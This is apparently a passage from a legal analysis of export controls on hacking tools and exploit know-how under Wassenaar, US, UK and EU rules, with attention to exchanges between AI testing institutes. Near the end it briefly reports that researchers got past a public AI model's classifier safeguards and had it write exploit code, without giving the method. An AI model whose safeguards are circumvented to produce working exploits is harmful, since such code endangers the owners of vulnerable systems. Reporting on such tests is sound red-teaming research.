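Wolf told the hearing that BIS would not adopt the draft as written. The companies also wanted changes beyond the US rule because, as Mulholland explained, an exception in US law would not help a researcher in Poland who needed a Polish license to write to VMware. On March 1, 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States would not apply the 2013 intrusion software controls and would ask Wassenaar to delete them entirely, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues.

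Deleting the controls required the consent of all 41 members, most of whom already had them in their own law. The attempt failed in December 2016, as the Associated Press reported in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016). The members later agreed to narrower wording, which was added to the list on December 7, 2017.

| Subject | 2013 wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
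| Attack tooling (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Software updates (4.D.4) | No special treatment | Not controlled if the system's owner or administrator authorizes the update and the result is neither attack tooling nor intrusion software |
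| Know-how (4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c) | No exclusion for defensive work | The entries "do not apply to" vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |

The list defines both excluded activities. Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to" the people or organizations responsible for carrying out or coordinating remediation, or analyzing it with them, to resolve the vulnerability. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with those responsible for carrying out or coordinating remediation, to deal with the incident.

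Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, praised the result, as did parts of the security press. Grooten (2017), for example, praised it in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* and also thought it sensible for the Arrangement to cover digital weapons at all.

### Which objections survived

With the 2017 changes, the members largely met the objection about bug reports. Researchers no longer need a license under these entries to tell a software maker abroad exactly how an exploit works, provided the aim is to get the flaw fixed. People responding to an attack can also exchange information without waiting for a license, because an exclusion requires no application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later issued guidance on applying both exclusions.

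Both exclusions depend on who receives the information and why, which limits their use in AI testing. They easily cover a flaw report from an AI institute to a foreign software maker, but probably not a transcript sent to a foreign counterpart to compare models' scores, because the counterpart is neither responsible for a repair nor seeking one. The exclusions also cover only technology, so a controlled attack tool attached to a bug report still needs its own authorization.

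The new wording on tooling helped malware recovery tools because it no longer covers software that merely communicates with malware. The note on updates addressed Symantec's objection that some firms use exploits to patch products that their makers no longer support.

The 2017 changes only partly helped multinational companies, because Wassenaar added no general exemption for transfers within a company. Google may share a flaw in its browser with the engineers abroad who will fix it, because that is vulnerability disclosure. But Goodwin had also described a team in the United States, Australia and Japan that builds a tool for testing a new product before release. If that tool is an attack tool, or the team exchanges exploit know-how to build it, neither exclusion clearly applies.

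The objection about penetration testing still applies almost in full after the 2017 changes. The definition of intrusion software still does not mention consent, and Lichtenbaum and colleagues read the amended text as concentrating the controls on exploit toolkits and penetration-testing tools. The presumption of denial for zero-days was in BIS's draft but never in the Wassenaar text, so it disappeared when BIS dropped the draft.

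The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the amendments as a partial success. When it adopted the rest of the 2017 list in October 2018, it again left out the intrusion software entries and was still considering whether to seek further changes. It did not issue a rule for American exporters until *Information Security Controls* (2021).

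## The US rule of 2021 and its exception for authorized cybersecurity exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its interim rule on October 21, 2021, nearly four years after the Wassenaar members narrowed the wording. The rule added attack tools (4A005 and 4D004) and exploit know-how (4E001.c) to the Commerce Control List, and included the 2017 exclusions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Exporters now need authorization to send these items almost anywhere except Canada. But the rule also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets them export to most destinations without applying for a license.

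ACE depends heavily on who the buyer is, unlike the Wassenaar entries. This fits the aim BIS announced in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) that American companies should not be "fueling authoritarian practices".

BIS planned for the rule to take effect on January 19, 2022, but a week before that date it postponed the rule to March 7, partly to prepare more guidance. On May 26 it published amendments in the Federal Register (2022), effective the same day. They revised the exception, mainly by specifying who counts as a government recipient, and did not change the entries for hacking tools. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still had the May 2022 wording on August 6, 2026.

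ACE depends on the country groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group E consists of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Group D has 47 entries, sorted by reason for concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are in neither group.

| Recipient of a controlled item | Can the exporter use ACE? |
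|---|---|
| Anyone in a Group E country | No |
| Government end user of a Group D country | No, apart from a narrow allowance for Israel and Taiwan |
| Government end user of any other country | Yes |
| Private party in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only for favored recipients, vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports |
| Private party anywhere else | Yes |

In every row, the exporter loses the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without permission.

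### Is the item controlled at all?

An exporter needs the exception for authorized cybersecurity exports (ACE) only for items on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains how it reads the list in *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, a set of 34 answers. BIS first issued them on November 12, 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*, and revised them in February 2022.

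In answer 9, BIS states that an unpublished, machine-executable exploit is not a "cybersecurity item", the term for everything that ACE covers. The exploit is EAR99, so a firm in Virginia can normally email it to London without a license or an exception. Military exploits may instead come under the ITAR, the stricter rules for arms. In the same answer, BIS treats an exploit that installs separate spyware, a case the Wassenaar text left unclear, as intrusion software and therefore as EAR99.

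That reading favors exporters, but it has limits. In answer 17, BIS says that a commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits that "jailbreak" phones (remove the manufacturer's restrictions) could fall under 4D004. A package that contains both an exploit and the means to launch it could therefore be hard to classify.

The status of source code is also less certain. Answer 9 concerns only machine-executable exploits. Answer 24 extends the same treatment to exploit code that a researcher sends privately to a software maker, but no answer directly addresses readable exploit code that one institute sends another for research. If comments in the code explain how to build such exploits, BIS could regard them as know-how.

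Unpublished exploit know-how is a cybersecurity item, as BIS confirms in answer 10, unless one of the 2017 exclusions applies. Much other security information never fell under the entry. BIS gives as examples descriptions of attackers' tactics, names of products that seem to have a flaw, and warnings to owners that someone may have broken into their systems.

In Answer 34, BIS explains which penetration-testing tools are controlled. The controls cover tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that meet the definition of intrusion software. They do not cover port scanners, which look for open connections on a machine; packet sniffers, which record network traffic; or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. BIS adds that a tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools is not controlled. Exporters have reason to be careful with that statement,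 because software can also meet the definition by defeating protections such as a sandbox. A tool that launches sandbox escapes could still be controlled even if it makes no attempt to hide.

BIS confirms in answer 8 that the general exclusions for published material and fundamental research apply here too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* notes that published information loses this status when a company builds it into a proprietary product. An institute that plans to publish its scores but keep its exploit write-ups secret can probably claim the research exclusion only for the scores.

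### Group D governments and people who work for them

If the item is on the list and the destination is outside Group E, the exporter next checks for a "government end user" of a Group D country. The term covers national, regional and local bodies and anyone acting on their behalf. Since May 2022 the definition has listed examples, including government research institutions and international governmental organizations. The list also includes utilities, transport companies and arms suppliers in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the votes or can appoint most of the board. The interim rule had counted all arms suppliers.

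UK AISI is a government end user, but Britain is not in Group D, so the Virginia firm can send it attack tools and exploit know-how under ACE. The firm would need a license or another exception to send them to a government laboratory in Saudi Arabia.

Under the rule, government end users include individuals as well as offices. In answer 25, a security professional plans to train the defenders of a corporate partner in a D:1 country, and learns that a few local officials and their technical consultants will attend. BIS says the session needs a license because the officials and consultants are government end users. The partner's own staff could have received the material under ACE.

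ACE does not cover exports to these governments even for vulnerability disclosure, so an exporter needs a license to send a Group D agency an attack tool, even to help it repair a flaw. The exclusion in entry 4E001, however, removes know-how from the list whoever the recipient is, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in the interim rule. A reader of the FAQ could miss this, because Answer 20 says that exports to Group D governments require a license "even if the export is for" disclosure or incident response, and does not mention that excluded know-how is no longer a cybersecurity item.

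The narrow allowance covers places in both Group D and Group A:6, a list of more trusted destinations. Their national computer security incident response teams may receive any cybersecurity item to respond to an incident, disclose a vulnerability or support an investigation or prosecution. Their police and courts may receive only "digital artifacts", meaning software or information found on a system that shows how someone used or compromised it. The artifacts must relate to an attack on a favored recipient, such as a bank. The interim text had accidentally let anyone in these places receive artifacts and let the police receive any cybersecurity item. BIS corrected both mistakes in May 2022.

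Only Israel and Taiwan now qualify for the allowance. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022) also listed Cyprus, but Cyprus has since left Group D, so its government can receive items under the ordinary terms of ACE. The allowance does not help an Israeli or Taiwanese government institute that tests AI models but is not the national response team.

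The United Arab Emirates left Group D on July 10, 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It had been in D:3 and D:4, so private Emirati companies could already receive hacking tools under ACE. The change extends ACE to Emirati government bodies and state-owned companies. The same rule gave the Emirates access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, but that exception does not cover hacking tools or exploit know-how for any country. Nicaragua, which was outside Group D in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), is now in it.

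### Private recipients in D:1 and D:5

Private parties in most of the world may receive controlled items under ACE. Those in D:1 or D:5 countries, such as China, Russia and Vietnam, generally may not, with three exceptions.

The first is for "favorable treatment" recipients: US subsidiaries, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil medical institutions, including those that do medical research. They may receive attack tools and exploit know-how, but not the network surveillance equipment that BIS added to the list in the same rule. The definition of a government end user excludes them, so even a public hospital in Vietnam seems to qualify.

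The provision for subsidiaries largely settles American companies' 2015 complaint about sharing within a company. In answer 14, BIS says ACE covers internal transfers by any company headquartered in the United States to any country not under embargo. A European company has no equivalent right to send American-origin tools to its Chinese branch.

Another carve-out covers vulnerability disclosure and incident response. It is broader than the Wassenaar exclusions, which apply only to technology, because ACE also lets the exporter send the tool itself. A researcher could attach controlled software to a bug report for a private Chinese software maker. But BIS says in answer 30 that a customer in a D:1 country does not qualify just because it wants to improve its security.

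The last carve-out is for deemed exports. Under ACE, a laboratory in Virginia may show notes containing exploit know-how to a Chinese engineer on its staff, but it would usually need a license to email them to that engineer in Shanghai. The carve-out does not apply if the engineer is acting for the Chinese government, and ACE excludes nationals of Group E countries entirely.

### Use without the owner's permission

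The final condition applies to every recipient, including those in Britain and Japan. An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will be used to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

The US exception requires consent, which is missing from the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software. A penetration test ordered by the client meets this condition, as does an exercise on an institute's own cyber range. For a covert operation against someone else's network, the exporter would need a license or a different exception, even if an allied intelligence agency were running the operation.

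Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, warn that BIS interprets "reason to know" broadly and does not have to show that the exporter knew of the misuse. They advise exporters to check recipients in proportion to the risk. An AI laboratory that lends an attack tool to a foreign institute would be wise to ask what will happen to the tool after the test and who else in the institute's government can use it.

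### Research, training and remote testing

Scientists often exchange information about flaws, or compare transcripts, without trying to fix a particular flaw. BIS confirms in answer 22 that these exchanges are not vulnerability disclosure, because disclosure requires a recipient who is responsible for a repair.

This matters little between American and British institutes, because ACE covers the exchange whatever its purpose, provided nobody plans unauthorized use. It matters for recipients outside the exception, such as a government laboratory in a Group D country. BIS's examples of responsible parties in answer 19 include system administrators, bug bounty organizers, emergency response teams, software developers and standards organizations. The list omits AI testing institutes, but it is only illustrative, and an institute that coordinates a repair could qualify for that work.

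A catalog course open to the public is outside the regulations. According to BIS's answer 23, the treatment of other training depends on who is learning, why, what the trainer conveys and what the students will do with it. Exercises in which teams attack and defend a system to find and repair its flaws may count as disclosure or incident response. Teaching a foreign organization to exploit a particular flaw in support of offensive operations counts as neither, and ACE does not cover it.

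Answer 31 concerns a penetration tester with clients abroad. If the tester runs the tool from a server in the United States, no export takes place. Running a program on the client's machine is not necessarily an export either, but downloading the tool onto the client's network first could require a license. A tester who travels with the tool on a laptop can often use the "tools of the trade" provision of License Exception TMP.

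An American firm could therefore attack a British cyber range from Virginia without exporting its tools. If it then sends a report to London explaining how the exploits work, the report is a separate export. BIS wrote the answer about people operating their own tools, several years before the June 2026 dispute over whether access to an AI model is an export.

### Encryption

Many penetration-testing products never come under ACE because they contain encryption. When a finished product has working encryption features that are controlled, the older encryption entries take priority over the new ones. BIS names password cracking and 128- or 256-bit file encryption as features that can place a tool in entry 5D002. The exporter can then use License Exception ENC if the export meets its conditions. Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* (2022) notes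 that ENC requires reports for certain exports and ACE requires none.

One product can fall under several entries. If the manufacturer removes the encryption, the tool falls under 4D004 instead. Source code for the attack functions may fall under the new entries when it is exported without the encryption code. The know-how behind those functions may also fall under them. An institute sharing part of a tool cannot assume that the classification of the whole product applies to that part.

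Until May 2022, an exporter could have exploited this overlap by adding encryption to an attack tool and shipping it under ENC, which had no rule against unauthorized use. BIS closed the loophole by adding the same restriction to ENC for penetration tools, code-breaking items and some automated vulnerability tools. Products for secretly intercepting communications face still stricter controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, those controls override both the encryption and the cybersecurity entries.

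### License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV, like ACE, covers government work. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out this exception, which has one part for friendly governments and another for the US government.

The 2021 rule excluded cybersecurity items from the provision for friendly governments, so a company that sells a hacking tool to a Japanese ministry has to rely on the exception for authorized cybersecurity exports (ACE) and meet its conditions.

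The part for the US government is still available. A federal agency such as CAISI may export an item for its own official use, or to carry out a program with a foreign government if the program is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". Contractors who provide scientific or technical support count as part of the agency if they work in a government facility or under the direct supervision of a federal employee.

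A firm that works from its own offices can use a separate provision for cooperative programs, but it needs more paperwork. The agreement or arrangement with the foreign government must be in operation, and the firm must have a contract with the US agency to provide the items. The head of the agency, or a designee, must also give written permission that states which items the firm may send, to whom and with what restrictions.

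These provisions could permit exports that ACE does not, including some to Group D governments. It is less clear whether an informal exchange between two testing institutes is a program "authorized by law", and a cautious lawyer would want to see the underlying agreement.

### The legal weight of the FAQ

BIS's answers are guidance and do not have the force of a regulation. The bureau can change them without publishing a new rule, and if an answer conflicts with the regulation, the regulation prevails. Courts do not have to accept the answers either. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only when the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official and carefully considered.

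The FAQ still matters in practice because BIS administers the licensing system and helps enforce it. BIS also told commenters in the Federal Register that it would use FAQs to clarify the scope of the license requirements, so it would be awkward for the agency to disown them later. An exporter who followed an answer closely would have good evidence of good faith, but no guarantee of immunity.

Some of the FAQ's answers are better supported than others. Its treatment of ordinary exploits follows from the control list, which omits intrusion software itself. Its exemption for an exploit that also delivers spyware rests mainly on answer 9, since the wording of 4D004 contains no such exemption. The FAQ is also out of date in places. It cites paragraph numbers that BIS replaced in May 2022, and answer 34 describes attack tooling in the 2013 wording, which the Wassenaar members abandoned in 2017.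 For a valuable or doubtful export, a company would do better to ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion.

### The criticisms and BIS's replies

The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with 264 in 2015. Several commenters called the rule complicated, and some found the double negatives in ACE confusing; BIS then rearranged the text. It also expanded the definition of a government end user after complaints that the term was vague and overlapped with the favored recipients. When commenters asked what "reason to know" meant, BIS pointed them to the general definition of "knowledge" in the regulations and declined to write special guidance for the security industry.

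A more serious objection concerned people who act on behalf of governments. One company said exporters would have to check the affiliations of researchers and bug bounty hunters before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because a Group D government could otherwise obtain the items through an intermediary. That concern is reasonable, but BIS did not explain in its reply how a small research team should find out whom a pseudonymous bug hunter works for.

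Commenters also asked BIS to protect research exchanges unconnected to a particular repair. One suggested that BIS either state in the FAQ that the exclusions cover routine sharing of exploits for security purposes or widen the definition of fundamental research. BIS did neither. It replied that much of what the commenters wanted to share, such as information about attackers' methods, was never on the list. That is true of general threat information, but researchers who exchange unpublished instructions for building exploits still depend on ACE and on knowing who the recipient is.

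BIS estimated that the rule would add 170 license applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because of the rule's complexity. BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better figure and that it had consulted its industry advisory committees. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in applications and leaves out the work of deciding whether one is necessary, which is probably the larger expense for a rule like this. The number of applications is also uncertain, since BIS had no trade data for the new entries and extrapolated from general figures on technology exports.

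Lawyers disagreed about how useful the exception would be. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. Arnold & Porter expected it to permit most exports, but warned of costly delays while companies worked through the rules, especially those that had just suffered an attack. For exchanges among American, British and Japanese institutes, Arnold & Porter's view fits the rule's text better, because none of the country restrictions applies and the exporter mainly has to rule out unauthorized use.

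## British and European Union rules for the same items

Sending an exploit write-up from London to Virginia is a British export, and the American exception (ACE) does not apply to it. Britain adopted the Wassenaar entries as an EU member and kept them after leaving. England, Wales and Scotland now apply their own version of an older EU regulation, No. 428/2009, while Northern Ireland still follows current EU law. Both sets of rules use the same numbers as the American list for the intrusion software entries: 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software and 4E001.c for exploit know-how.

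### The British wording

The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) reproduces the entries as the Wassenaar members narrowed them in 2017. A note preserves the government's right to check that exporters who claim the exclusions for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response qualify for them.

The list defines cyber incident response as "the process of exchanging necessary information or 'software' on a cybersecurity incident" with those responsible for dealing with it. The American definition mentions only information. Including software has limited effect, because the exclusion applies to the technology entries, 4E001.a and 4E001.c, and not to the software entry, 4D004. The definition also appears among those for the military list, so it is unclear whether it applies to the dual-use entries.

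The same definitions include source code as a form of technology. If officials read the dual-use entries the same way, the doubt about an exploit's source code under American rules also exists in Britain.

### The 2015 guidance and the calculator

In August 2015 the Export Control Organisation, then the British licensing authority, published a notice on intrusion software tools. A month later, the University of Cambridge (2015) referred its researchers to the notice. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) describes it as the only national guidance devoted to the scope of these entries. That appears to be true within Europe, but BIS's 34 answers are also national guidance on their scope.

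The authority said it did not want to inhibit security research or stop exports for commercial and police use, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. It exempted mass-market software, so exporters could freely send abroad penetration-testing tools on general sale but not specialist ones. The notice was not legally binding, and the authority told exporters to take legal advice.

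Tom Cross, chief technology officer of the security startup Drawbridge, complained that companies would need a license to pass specialist tools between their own offices. The controls did apply to such transfers, but a general EU authorization probably already covered those to offices in the United States and Japan. He also objected to the time a license would take. The authority aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99 percent within 60, while new zero-days appeared every week.

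Cross's best argument concerned written research. He said that, under the notice, an analysis was controlled if it explained how an attack defeats a computer's protections and then runs instructions supplied from outside. The authority suggested that the analysis would probably not be controlled if the only result it described was opening a calculator. Researchers often open the Windows calculator as a harmless way to prove that an exploit works. Cross pointed out that a program that can open the calculator is already running outside instructions, and that no clear line separates it from a malicious one.

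AI benchmark runs, such as those in KEX-bench, also end in harmless proofs, so a British exporter could cite the calculator example to argue that a write-up of such a run is not controlled. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because a reader could keep the method and change only the last step.

The 2017 exclusions help researchers who report flaws, but not testers who develop exploits only to check a client's defenses. Companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they still find the rules unclear for this kind of work. One exporter of exploits said it had resolved its doubts by talking to its licensing authority.

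### Whether a finished exploit is on the list

British exporters have no assurance as clear as BIS's that ordinary exploits are not on the control list. Bromley and Brockmann, citing the British notice of 2015, report that some governments regard transfers of exploits as controlled. An unnamed official told them that the entries cover exploits unless the transfer is part of vulnerability disclosure. A company that sells exploits to governments took the same view.

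The text of the list suggests otherwise, because it leaves out intrusion software itself. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) confirm this for the EU. The officials may have meant exploits that deliver spyware, or exploits sold together with instructions. Government documents have also used the concept imprecisely. The UK government's *Exporting software and technical information* (2016) illustrated a transfer with a small firm sharing software "specially designed to modify end-user data and avoid detection by computer monitoring tools". That description is close to the definition of intrusion software, not of the tools that the list controls.

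A finished exploit is therefore probably not on Britain's control list either, but an institute that wants certainty can ask the licensing authority or send the file under a license that would cover it if it were listed.

### Does UK AISI need a license?

UK AISI apparently needs a licence to export anything on the dual-use list. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and so belongs to the Crown, the legal term for the British state, but the Crown's exemption from export licensing is narrow.

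The Export Control Joint Unit, which now runs British export licensing, explains in *Notice to exporters 2017/19* (2017) that the Export Control Act 2002 does not bind the Crown for goods on the military list. If the Ministry of Defence owns such an item and keeps the right to dispose of it, someone acting for the ministry may export it without a license. The exporter must first obtain a letter from the ministry's team in the unit. A letter from any other part of the ministry is not valid.

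The unit's fuller guidance, *Crown exemption for controlled military list equipment and technology*, rules out the exemption for anything controlled under "the EU dual use regulation". That label is out of date for most of Britain, but the exemption still covers only the military list, and the hacking entries are on the dual-use list. UK AISI's status as a government body therefore does not by itself allow it to send an attack tool or an exploit write-up abroad.

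The guidance says that other departments "have their own arrangements for Crown exemption" but does not describe them. UK AISI's department could have one for military-list items. It would be unlikely to cover dual-use items, because even the Ministry of Defence has no exemption for those.

Ownership also matters. Suppose a firm in Manchester develops a military hacking tool under a contract with the Ministry of Defence. Even if the contract vests the tool in the Crown, the exemption does not automatically apply until ownership formally passes to the ministry. Until then, the firm needs a license to send the tool to an American partner. If the tool is dual-use and the customer is UK AISI, a license is necessary regardless of who owns the tool.

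### Britain's open general licenses

UK AISI can meet this requirement without applying for permission each time by registering to use an open general license, which has fixed terms and is open to any exporter. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) took effect on June 25, 2026 and covers most of the dual-use list. It replaced one license for EU countries and another for seven partners, including the United States, Japan and Australia, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026).

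Exporters may use this license to send items under any of the three hacking entries to the United States, the EU member states, Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The license excludes the especially sensitive items in Annex IIg, but none of the three entries appears there in the British list.

The government also added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and several British territories, because it had consistently approved exports to them and judged the risk low. For these places, it excluded 4D004 and 4E001.c, but not 4A005 or the general entry 4E001.a, which covers technology for using attack tools. A British institute could apparently send a Korean counterpart the operating manual for an attack tool but not the tool. It could also send a machine built to deliver intrusion software, though any attack software on the machine would probably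 need its own license. India is not on the list of destinations, so a British exporter needs an individual license where an American one could use ACE.

The exporter must keep records for at least four years after the end of the year of the transfer and must cooperate with audits. It cannot use the license if the government has warned it that the items may serve a prohibited purpose, such as chemical weapons or certain military uses, or if it knows of such a purpose itself. If it only suspects one, it must make all reasonable inquiries and satisfy itself that the suspicion is wrong before using the license. Exporting without a valid license, or in breach of its terms, can bring up to ten years in prison, although most cases end in a financial settlement with the tax authority.

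Unlike ACE, the British license has no condition about whether the target computer's owner consents. The license gives no permission under other laws, including computer crime laws, which narrows the difference. But a British exporter does not lose its authorization just because it has reason to know that a foreign agency will use a tool covertly.

Some partners also have a defense license. The UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025) covered trade among Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defense partnership. Its dual-use part included the hacking entries, but both sides of a transfer had to belong to an "Authorised User Community" of vetted organizations. On April 8, 2026, the government revoked this version and replaced it with an updated license of the same name, so the route between Britain and the United States stayed open. According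 to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026), the new version also permits exports to the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed. For an AI testing institute outside the vetted community, the general dual-use license is more useful.

Finished exploits and other unlisted items can still need a license under Britain's military end-use control. Since 2022 the licensing authority has been able to require a license when an item may be for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for someone developing items on their behalf. Britain counts China as an embargoed destination for this purpose. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the authority had used the control to stop or check exports of surveillance technology.

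### The EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies directly in every member state, and its Annex I contains the hacking entries. Items in the annex need a license when they are exported from the Union, as the European Commission (2025) restated when it updated the annex. Only items in Annex IV also need a license for transfers within the Union, and the hacking entries are not among them, so a laboratory in Paris can send an attack tool or an exploit write-up to Berlin without a license. Commercial documents for such transfers must state that the items are subject to control if they leave the EU.

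American law treats EU member states as separate countries for export control. If the Paris laboratory received its exploit write-up from Virginia, passing it to Berlin is a reexport under the EAR, although License Exception ACE will normally cover it.

The EU has a general authorization, called EU001, for exports to close partners. It covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Regulation (EU) 2020/2171* (2020) added the United Kingdom to the list on January 1, 2021.

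EU001 appears to cover all three hacking entries. Before the 2021 regulation, it included everything in Annex I except the items in Annex IIg, which did not list the hacking entries (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749*, 2020). The exclusions are now in Section I of Annex II. The British open license applies the same section to exports from Northern Ireland, but it excludes 4D004 and 4E001.c separately for South Korea. This would be unnecessary if the section already excluded them.

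South Korea, Singapore and India are outside EU001, so an exporter in France or Germany needs a different license to send them attack tools or exploit know-how.

The EU keeps the Wassenaar exemptions for public-domain information and basic scientific research, as the general notes reproduced by EU Monitor confirm.

National authorities interpret the regulation and issue most licenses, so two member states can treat the same transfer differently. Member states may also add their own controls to protect public security or human rights. Germany, for example, controls technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported. Bromley and Brockmann also found disagreement about software that a customer uses on a remote server without downloading it, and the EU is preparing common guidance on such transfers.

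### Unlisted cyber-surveillance items

Article 5 of the regulation extends control to some cyber-surveillance items that are not in Annex I. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the ..." by taking or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. The control is meant to prevent their use in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

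An exporter needs a license if its national authority tells it that an unlisted item may be intended for such a use. If the exporter learns of the intended use on its own, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license.

The 2024 guidelines limit the duty to notify to products designed mainly for covert surveillance, even if they have other possible uses. The exporter must also have positive knowledge of the planned misuse; a theoretical risk is not enough. But an exporter cannot avoid the duty by failing to investigate. The Council expects exporters to check the product and the buyer for warning signs, such as marketing that promotes covert use or a customer with ties to a repressive government. The guidelines are not legally binding on exporters, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard in *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch-all controls*.

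Spyware is an obvious candidate for Article 5 because it is not itself on the list. An exploit from an AI test fits much less well, since a laboratory that has a model attack an operating system kernel wants to measure the model, not design a product to watch people. Under the guidelines, network security products are also generally outside the control. Article 5 could still apply if someone adapted the exploit for a surveillance company.

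As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no reports that a member state had used Article 5 to require a license or that a company had notified an authority under it. They suggest its narrow wording may be the reason. There may be unreported cases, but exporters have no published decisions to learn from.

The Council states in the guidelines that the controls are not meant to affect security researchers who share information to fix products. It adds in a footnote that listed surveillance items need export authorization even when their use is legitimate. An institute can rely on the statement about researchers when it reports a flaw, but not when it sends a foreign partner an attack tool for a benchmark.

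### The EU AI Office and France's institute

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, oversees the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, brings together existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. The two may exchange attack tools and exploit write-ups as freely as any other parties inside the EU. Either can use EU001 to send them to the United Kingdom or the United States if it meets the conditions, but would need a separate license to send them to South Korea.

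The guidelines contain no exemption for public bodies. France could argue that work for its security services falls outside the regulation, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That argument would be harder to make for an ordinary comparison of AI models.

The AI Office is in a more awkward position because it is part of the Commission, and national authorities license exports. The Commission would have to ask a member state, presumably Belgium, for permission under a regulation that it helps to administer. The Council wrote its guidelines for companies and did not discuss exports by the Commission. EU001 avoids most of this problem for exports to close partners, but not for exports to countries it does not cover.

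### The three systems side by side

The table assumes that the material is unpublished and that the exchange is neither vulnerability disclosure nor incident response.

| Question | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a finished exploit on the dual-use list? | Usually not, according to BIS | Probably not, but officials have been less clear | No, according to the 2024 guidelines, though national views may differ |
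| How can attack tools and know-how go to close partners? | ACE | Open general license, after registration | EU001 |
| Can attack software go to South Korea or India without an individual license? | Yes, under ACE | No | Not under EU001 |
| Does a government institute have its own exemption? | Federal agencies can use License Exception GOV | The Crown exemption does not cover dual-use items | None in the guidelines |
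| What can catch unlisted items? | Controls on certain users and uses | Controls including military end use | Controls including Article 5 on cyber-surveillance |

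## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American export law also controls certain users and uses, and these controls can apply even to items that are on no control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them against two Anthropic AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off worldwide. The dispute was over whether a person abroad who uses a model on an American server has received an export, whereas earlier disputes over hacking tools had concerned files and explanations that one person sends to another.

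### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the models on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

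Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

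At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

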